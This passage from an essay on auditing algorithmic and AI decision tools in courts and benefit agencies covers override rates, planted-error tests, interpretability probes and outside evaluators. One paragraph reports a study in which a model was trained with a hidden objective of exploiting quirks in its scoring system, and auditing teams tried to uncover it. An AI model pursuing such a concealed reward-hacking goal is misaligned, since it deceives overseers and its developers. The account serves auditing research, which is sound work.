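| Overrules at random | 12% | 12 of 100 | 108 of 900 | 196 |

The first two reviewers each leave 100 mistakes, although one catches none of the tool's errors and the other catches 60 percent. If people working without the tool also made 100 mistakes, a trial would show no effect with either reviewer. The last two reviewers have the same override rate, but one leaves almost twice as many mistakes as the other.

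The measured average effect can also depend on how researchers distribute cases among judges. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) shows this using simulations based on the Dane County data.

There is some direct evidence that judges accept bad advice. Albright cites a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl of cases in which someone had miscalculated the sentence recommended by official guidelines. Mistakenly high or low recommendations changed the sentences that judges imposed. These were arithmetic errors on a form, which are among the easiest errors to check.

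Researchers can't wait for convenient mistakes, though, so a better experiment would plant them:

1. Take closed cases and have several experts work out the correct result in each.
2. Put errors into some of the recommendations or drafts, such as a wrong date or a precedent that says the opposite, and leave the others alone.
3. Give them to reviewers as part of their usual workload, without marking which ones contain errors.
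4. Have another group decide the same cases with no recommendation.
5. Count how many planted errors the reviewers corrected and how much correct advice they overruled.

Comparing reviewers who saw bad recommendations with reviewers who saw none shows how much harm the recommendations did. If 90 percent of reviewers without recommendations get a case right, but only 60 percent of those who saw a bad one do, the bad recommendation misled about 30 percent of the reviewers who saw it.

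The test needs enough errors to estimate the catch rate precisely. A reviewer who catches 10 out of 20 could have a true catch rate from about 27 to 73 percent. With 50 out of 100, the range narrows to about 40 to 60 percent. A court could also plant errors in live cases, but only if someone reliably removed them before the decision took effect.

Williams considers the rate at which people catch wrong output the most critical figure for legal AI, but doubts that statistics can help with generated text. When software searches a fixed set of documents for relevant ones, a tester can count how many it missed, but a generated brief has no such total. Planting errors partly solves this problem because the tester knows how many there are. This also works for omissions, since the tester can delete the leading case from a good draft and see whether any reviewer asks for it. However, the result measures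 only the reviewers' performance and does not measure how often the software leaves a case out.

### Reviewing a language model's recommendations

Experienced lawyers and judges miss errors in AI-written text. Two federal judges withdrew or replaced faulty orders, and *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a case in which a lawyer filed invented precedents without noticing, and the trial court relied on them in an order that an appeals court later threw out. These cases don't show how often reviewers miss errors, because nobody counts the errors they catch.

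The most useful experiment so far concerns default judgments, which a court can grant when the person being sued doesn't respond. For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) worked with the Superior Court of Los Angeles on lawsuits by companies that buy old debts. Defendants respond in only 6 percent of the court's debt collection cases, so court staff usually have to find mistakes without an opponent to point them out. Staff spend an average of four minutes per case checking more than a dozen legal requirements.

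The researchers checked 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. In 4 percent, the court should have refused judgment because of a serious defect, such as the company having sued too late. In 10 percent, the court should have reduced the amount, and in 32 percent, it should have made the company fix errors before it granted judgment. The researchers also checked 92 randomly chosen requests for judgment. Six had a serious defect, and the court rejected none of those six.

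No AI was involved in those failures. The court receives up to 30,000 such requests a year. At four minutes each, they take 2,000 hours, or about one person's working year. The law students who checked the 188 cases for the researchers took about 14 minutes per case. At that pace the court would need about three and a half people, which doesn't seem excessive for reading each file before ordering someone to pay.

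The researchers built an assistant on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. The assistant marks each requirement as met or not met in a case and quotes the relevant passage, with a link to the page. The researchers then trained 66 other law students for 80 minutes and gave each 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Some students, chosen at random, could use the assistant.

Worledge and colleagues report that students with an AI assistant were right about 94 percent of the time on an average requirement, compared with 88 percent for those without it, and were about a quarter faster. Students with the assistant caught most of its mistakes, but they sometimes accepted wrong advice on points that students without it got right.

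Each group made 1,428 checks (204 case reviews with seven requirements each). Based on the published accuracy rates, students working alone got about 165 wrong, the assistant alone about 105, and students with the assistant about 90. If the students caught more than half of the assistant's mistakes, at most about 50 of those 90 errors came from the assistant. The other 40 or so must have come from students overruling correct advice. Their review reduced the total number of errors, but these new mistakes offset much of the benefit of their corrections.

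The gains also varied by type of defect. When a company asked for more money than it had originally claimed, students with the assistant caught 17 out of 18 cases, compared with 11 for students without it. When the file didn't properly prove who owned the debt, both groups caught three out of six. The numbers are small, but inadequate proof of ownership is a serious defect because the company may be collecting a debt that belongs to someone else.

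The assistant quotes the file because earlier experiments found that free-form explanations make people more likely to accept wrong advice. That was a sensible choice, but every student with the assistant saw the quotations, so the experiment can't show how much they helped. Quotations also work better for some errors than others, because a student can check a quoted date in seconds but can't confirm from a quotation that a document is missing.

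The experiment didn't test time pressure directly either. Students with the assistant took a little over four minutes per case, close to the court's average, but they were allowed ten. They also had a checklist, which the court's standard procedure doesn't include, and they did the job for only one evening. Court staff have more experience, but also more time to get used to an assistant that is nearly always right.

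### What to audit

Override rates are the obvious first measure, because an agency can calculate them from records it should already have. *Judging Risk*, an article in the California Law Review, recounts a lawsuit over cash bail in Harris County, Texas, in which a federal judge found that local judges departed from recommendations to release people up to 66 percent of the time. An appeals court agreed that the county's system violated due process because bail decisions were arbitrary in practice. In Europe, an override rate near zero could matter just as much legally, because of the SCHUFA ruling on when a score counts as a decision.

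An auditor can't tell from an override rate alone whether the reviewers are any good. Angelova and colleagues found that their best and worst judges overruled the algorithm at similar rates and in similar kinds of cases. The rate is more useful when an auditor breaks it down by judge, defendant's race, and whether the override was harsher or more lenient than the algorithm's advice. A sudden change in the rate also merits review, particularly in an election year.

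Recorded reasons for overrides help an auditor find out what information the reviewer had that the tool lacked. If a judge keeps overriding the tool to detain people because they live out of state, an auditor can test whether such people miss court more often. Reviewers should sometimes have to explain why they agreed as well, because requiring paperwork only for disagreement gives a busy reviewer one more reason to agree.

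Review time is easy to record but hard to interpret. Very short times are good evidence of poor review. Four minutes for a dozen requirements leaves 20 seconds for each, which is too short to search a file that averages 55 pages. Long times are weak evidence of good review, because a reviewer who spends 20 minutes might have been reading carefully or might have been away from the desk.

Outcomes after an override are the most informative evidence but also the easiest to misread, because an auditor can see a crime committed by someone who was released but can't see that a detention was needless. Counting only visible failures therefore makes harsh judges look better than lenient ones. Angelova and colleagues corrected for this using thousands of randomly assigned cases, but even they couldn't reliably measure the performance of most individual judges.

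A bad recommendation that the reviewer accepted looks the same in these records as a good one. To find the bad ones, someone has to redo a random sample of approved cases from the original file, preferably without seeing the recommendation. Los Angeles courts had been granting defective judgments without noticing until the researchers did roughly this with 188 cases.

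## Applying the legal experience to more capable systems

Redoing a sample of approved cases is simple when the reviewer knows which steps to repeat. It is harder with an AI agent, a language model that chooses its own steps and uses other software to carry them out, because the agent may take different steps each time it processes the same file.

Suppose a state agency uses an agent to review home care for disabled people. It opens a claimant's file, requests medical and wage records, reads a few hundred pages and recommends weekly hours of care, which an official approves or changes. Nora, an invented claimant, gets 40 hours. The agent recommends 25, on these grounds:

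- her doctor's report of 3 March states that she can wash without help;
- her wages put her in the second income band;
- 25 hours at $22 an hour cost $550 a week;
- her daughter, who lives nearby, can reasonably provide the other 15 hours.

Nora can check the first three with her file, the published income bands and a calculator. The last is a judgement, because people who agree on where the daughter lives and when she works could still disagree about how much care she should provide. An agent that recommended bail decisions would mix facts and judgements in the same way. Anyone can look up whether a defendant missed a hearing, but whether a new job makes them unlikely to miss another is a matter of opinion until the trial date.

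### Which demands the agency could meet

In *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Katyal (2022) describes a West Virginia case much like Nora's. A 27-year-old woman with severe developmental disabilities could no longer stay in her family home after a vendor's secret algorithm cut her Medicaid funds from $130,000 to $72,000. The federal court objected that the vendor had no "ascertainable standards", disclosed none of the factors and did not explain her individual result. The table compares this court's demands, and those of other courts, with what Nora's agency could supply.

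| What courts have asked for | Could the agency supply it? | What would be missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The inputs (*Walls*, Idaho) | In full, if the agent logs every record it opens | Records it never looked for |
| The software version (*Chun*) | In full, if someone keeps the model | Nothing |
| Source code (*Pickett*, BOSCO) | In full, but with little benefit | The meaning of the learned numbers |
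| Standards and factors (West Virginia) | In part | How much each factor counted |
| The procedure "actually applied" (CJEU) | In part | Any influence that nobody thought to test |
| Research on whether the tool works for a group (*Ewert*) | In part | An agreed right answer for judgements |
| A result the person can recalculate (Houston) | In full for the $550, not at all for the 25 hours | A formula |
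| The risk model and its indicators (SyRI) | Not at all | A list of indicators separate from the model |

Houston is the hardest ruling to satisfy. Judge Smith faulted a score that no teacher could reproduce, and nobody can calculate Nora's 25 hours by hand. But the precedent he relied on concerned air traffic controllers who wanted their urine samples retested, not an explanation of how the test worked. An agency could offer something similar by saving the file and the model and letting Nora's expert run the case again. A second laboratory can find a mistake that the first one made, but a second run of the same model will probably repeat it, so her expert should also be free to run the file through a different model.

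If the model runs on a vendor's servers, the agency has to trust the vendor about which version ran. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a way to check, called FlashProve. A provider commits to a model in advance and then proves cryptographically that each response came from it, which would reveal whether someone had secretly substituted a cheaper model. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the proofs need 70 to 95 times as much computing as an ordinary run. If reading Nora's file costs 50 cents and the price rises in proportion, a proof would cost $35 to $48. That is too much to spend on every file but very little compared with the cost of a hearing. FlashProve is still a prototype, and its proofs can't establish whether Nora's daughter can do 15 hours of care.

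### Why source code explains little

Experts found the hidden function in New York's DNA program because a programmer had written it as a rule, in lines that someone could read. A trained model's code contains no rules about claimants. It is a general recipe for multiplying and adding, and the behaviour comes from the weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. A toy version with two weights, a and b, shows the problem:

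> recommend a cut if (a × weekly hours of family help) + (b × falls in the past year) is above 10

Suppose a program multiplies a claimant's hours of family help by a weight a and their number of falls by a weight b, then ends their care if the total is too high. A claimant has 14 hours of help and has fallen three times. If a is 1 and b is −2, the total is 14 − 6 = 8, and the claimant keeps their care. If b is +2, the total is 20 and they lose it, even though the code is identical. With two weights, a reviewer would spot the wrong sign immediately, but a large language model has billions of weights, and a single weight can slightly affect many unrelated answers.

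The programmer Andrej Karpathy has published a program of about 700 lines that can run a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. Even at ten lines an hour, the pace TrueAllele's co-founder assumed for reviewing its 170,000 lines of code, a reviewer could finish Karpathy's program in 70 hours. Reading the weights at one per second would take more than 220 years, and the reviewer would learn almost nothing from them.

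Code review is still worth doing on the ordinary software around the model, which fetches records, splits long files and handles database failures. If Nora's file is too long for the model to read at once, this software might drop the oldest pages without recording it, a mistake a reviewer could find in an afternoon. She would then lose evidence in much the same way as defendants did when the DNA program dropped a locus.

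### What interpretability research can add

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the activity inside a model represents. An auditor who suspects that race affects the agent's recommendations could use their methods like this:

1. Remove every mention of race from several thousand files, run the model on them and save its internal activity.
2. Train a small program, called a probe, to guess each claimant's race from that activity.
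3. If the probe succeeds, the model has picked up race from other clues, such as names or addresses. This doesn't yet show that it uses the information.
4. Suppress the pattern that the probe found and run the files again. If the recommendations change, race was probably affecting them.

In a similar 2025 study of hiring, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks added realistic details, such as a description of the company, to a simulated hiring task. Leading models then favoured some groups of candidates by up to 12 percentage points, despite instructions not to discriminate. The models' written reasoning showed no sign of this bias. In models with public weights, suppressing the internal patterns that represented race and sex usually reduced the gap to less than one percentage point.

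This works because the researchers knew what to look for. Finding everything that influenced an answer is much harder. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced the steps inside one of their models and reported satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In the 2026 experiments by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, tools that read internal activity were no better than the transcript for predicting the effect of an edit. An auditor today can therefore use interpretability to test a suspicion about Nora's case, but not to get a complete list of the reasons for the cut.

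### Levels of access

How much an auditor can do depends on what the vendor opens up.

| Access | What the auditor can do | A question it could help answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Queries only | Change a fact in the file and compare the answers | Would Nora keep 40 hours if her daughter lived further away? |
| Fine-tuning | Train a copy of the model on extra examples | Did the developer remove a bad habit or only suppress it? |
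| Internal states | Read and alter the model's activity during a run | Do traces of Nora's race affect the result? |
| Training records | Read the data, the developer's instructions and earlier test results | Did the developer reward the agent for saving money? |

Fine-tuning is the least obvious of these. Suppose an early version of the agent gave less care to people in certain postcodes, and the developer trained it to stop. If fine-tuning on a few dozen unrelated examples brings the behavior back, the developer's training had only suppressed it, and a future update could restore it by accident.

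In 2024 the computer scientist Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that querying a system is not enough for a rigorous audit. Auditors can try only a tiny share of possible inputs, so they will miss rare failures. With access to the model's weights, they can calculate which changes to an input would change the answer most and search for failures directly. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see documentation, training data and the developer's own test results, because these show where to look. They thought vendors could protect their secrets by having auditors work on site or through a restricted connection, as reviewers often do when inspecting source code in patent cases.

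Anthropic tested part of this argument in 2025. It trained a model with a hidden objective, which was to exploit known quirks in the system that scored its answers, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only query the model and failed. This is good evidence that query access alone can be insufficient, but the result doesn't show how much the weights contributed, because all three successful teams also had the training data.

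Some later work suggests that the weights are less important. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues found the cause of a model's coding mistakes using only queries and edits. In the hidden-objective test, the model could also reveal its objective when researchers had it write the user's side of the conversation, which requires only a more flexible kind of query. For Nora's agency, the training records are probably more useful than the weights. Idaho's worst problem was in the data behind its formula, and anyone could read an instruction to reward lower budgets in those records.

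### What large-scale testing can show about judgements

An agency can check facts and sums in every case. Ordinary software can recompute the $550 and confirm that the words the agent attributes to the doctor appear in the report of 3 March. It would be better for ordinary software to do the sum in the first place. From these checks, the agency can calculate an error rate for each kind of fact, and Nora can correct any mistake they miss.

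Judgements can't be marked against a list of correct answers, but testers can still check whether they depend on things they shouldn't. Suppose testers take 10,000 closed files and run each one twice, once with a name common among Black claimants and once with a name common among white claimants. The recommended hours differ in 300 pairs, and the Black claimant gets fewer in 200 of them. If the differences were random, the split should be close to 150 each way, and one this uneven would occur less than once in ten million tests. On net, one Black claimant in 100 loses hours because of a name, which Nora could never discover from her own case.

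Testers can also have experienced assessors decide a sample of files without seeing the agent's answers. If two assessors agree with each other on 80 percent of the files, and the agent agrees with each of them on 82 percent, it agrees with them about as often as they agree with each other, but its answers could still be wrong. For example, assessors who expect daughters to provide more care than sons will agree with an agent that learned the same expectation from their old decisions. Testers could expose this bias by swapping "daughter" for "son" in the files, but only if they think to check for it.

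Rare problems are the hardest to find. If testers see no serious mistakes in 1,000 files, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. If only 20 of those files concern people with cerebral palsy, the rate for that group could be as high as 14 percent. Arkansas's software failed that group, so an agency should test extra files from people with less common conditions instead of relying on a random sample alone.

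### Protective orders and confidential evaluation

Few claimants could pay for tests like these. A vendor will also resist handing over its training records, though a court can address its objection with a protective order. AI companies have recently tried a voluntary alternative, in which an outside evaluator studies confidential material and publishes conclusions. The most extensive example concerns how much AI is speeding up AI research, but a court could use the same terms in a case about benefits or bail.

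Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The company said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it was commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half people working at the company for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews with staff and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. By comparison, TrueAllele's owner had offered Pickett's side a supervised visit at which they could take handwritten notes.

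METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, although it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic told METR that it made the redactions to remove information that could help other AI developers.

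Readers can still argue about the unredacted evidence. One benchmark analysis puts the speed-up at 1.9 times, but the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR calculates it, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redacted material includes the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress, so outsiders have to take METR's word on one of the most important questions.

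METR negotiated one valuable protection, the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes older terms under which Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

METR has also disagreed with Anthropic, probably more than it would have if it only wanted to keep its access. In a May review, METR (2026) found that a February risk report from the company didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible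 that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

The biggest difference from a protective order is who decides what evidence to disclose. Under the order that the appeals court envisaged for Pickett, a judge decides what the company must produce, and the expert who reads it works for the side that wants to find fault. With METR, the company decides what to redact, and the people who have to rely on the findings can't see the redacted evidence even in confidence.

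A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the material but didn't prevent Anthropic from showing it to the committee privately, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne's argument closely resembles the case for a protective order, except that there is no judge to rule on it.

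Voluntary access can also stop. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British safety institute for testing. A benefits agency is in a stronger position than a parliamentary committee, because it can make access a condition of buying the system.

METR's task was harder than a court's in one way. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warns that it is premature to talk of auditing AI companies, because they don't make standardised, verifiable claims about risk and researchers have no settled methods for measuring it. An auditor of Nora's agent can compare her income band with a statute, but would face the problem Cotra describes when checking the judgement about her daughter, unless the agency had first written down what counts as reasonable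 help.

A court could combine the two models by appointing an evaluator with access like METR's and letting the judge, not the vendor, decide on redactions. Nora's expert and any appeals court could then read the sealed evidence. This would be expensive for one case, but the same evaluation could serve every claimant whose file was processed by that version of the system.

### Three positions on opaque systems

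The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, one of the researchers who tried to reconstruct COMPAS, argued in 2019 that nobody should use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable one performs as well. If an explanation matched the opaque model perfectly, the explanation could replace the model. If it doesn't match, it is wrong about some people. Rudin's best example is a set of rules that predicts an arrest within two years for:

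- men aged 18 to 20;
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences;
- anyone with more than three earlier offences.

Everyone else gets a prediction of no arrest. These rules were about as accurate as COMPAS on the Florida data, and a defendant can apply them in seconds. (They also show plainly that the prediction depends on sex, which a court might not allow.)

The wider evidence mostly supports Rudin when there are few inputs. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find mixed results on whether machine learning predicts crime better than older formulas. They suggest that its advantage is largest with text, sound and images, whereas risk tools use a short list of facts such as age and criminal record. Nora's file is hundreds of pages of text, so the case for simple models is weaker for her. An agency could still get much of the benefit by using a language model only to extract facts, such as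 the number of falls, and a published formula to turn them into hours. Nora could then correct the facts and redo the calculation, but no short formula can take account of everything a good assessor would notice about her daughter.

Others would accept an opaque system if it makes fewer mistakes than people do and someone tests it centrally. In a 2020 article, the law professor Aziz Huq found no general justification for a right to a human decision and proposed a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. Katyal cites Huq's view that constitutional law only weakly constrains the problems these systems raise for equality, due process and privacy. If Huq is right, claimants can't expect much from suing individually, which is a good reason to test the whole system.

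In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) proposes a way for courts to supervise such testing. Caputo wants government to become easier to understand and doesn't defend opacity for its own sake. Each agency would keep a dossier on a system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. An update that amounted to changing the rule would require a new legal process. Judges would defer to an agency because it had audited its system against set standards, rather than because of its expertise. US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them high-impact, so judges can't study each one from scratch. A $2 million evaluation covering 100,000 decisions would add $20 to the cost of each decision.

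Courts have relied on validation studies of TrueAllele, many of them by its own developer. Those rulings are a warning against deferring to audits of more capable systems unless the auditors are independent.

France's Constitutional Council ruled in June 2018 that public authorities may make some individual decisions by algorithm alone, but only if they can explain to the person, in detail and in terms the person can understand, how the algorithm worked in their case. The authority must also control any changes to the algorithm, so it can't rely solely on a system that rewrites its own rules without the authority's approval.

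The case for this position applies even if the model is accurate. An agency that can't tell Nora why it cut her hours can't defend the reason, drop it if it is bad or apply it to the next claimant, so the vendor's model determines policy in the agency's name. As with the GDPR, an authority may be able to avoid the rule by having an official approve every recommendation. It is also unclear how the condition on self-revising systems applies to a model that stays fixed until the vendor replaces it, though an agency that accepts each replacement without testing it has kept little control.

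Much of the disagreement between the first two positions comes down to numbers that nobody has collected:

> mistakes that remain = mistakes made × (1 − share that people get corrected)

Suppose an interpretable system makes 8,000 mistakes in 100,000 cases, while an opaque one makes 4,000. If claimants get only 5 percent of the opaque system's mistakes corrected, 3,800 remain. The interpretable system would need a correction rate above 52.5 percent to leave fewer uncorrected, and most people never appeal. If the two systems made 4,200 and 4,000 mistakes, a rate of 10 percent would be enough.

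An agency could measure both quantities. It could run the same closed files through the agent and through a published formula applied to the facts the agent extracts, then have assessors grade the results without knowing which system produced them. For the correction rate, it could randomly assign claimants to receive a letter with either the formula or the agent's reasons, and count how many real mistakes each group gets fixed. The agency should report both results separately for people with unusual conditions, since 4,000 mistakes are harder to tolerate if they all fall on one group than if they are spread evenly.

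Someone may think Nora is owed a reason even from a system that is nearly always right, so error rates can't settle whether the French position is correct. But an agency can test whether it meets the Council's condition. It could give its officials 100 files, change one fact in each, and ask them to predict the agent's new recommendation. If they predict no better than people who have never seen the agent's explanations, they probably can't explain to Nora how the agent decided her case.
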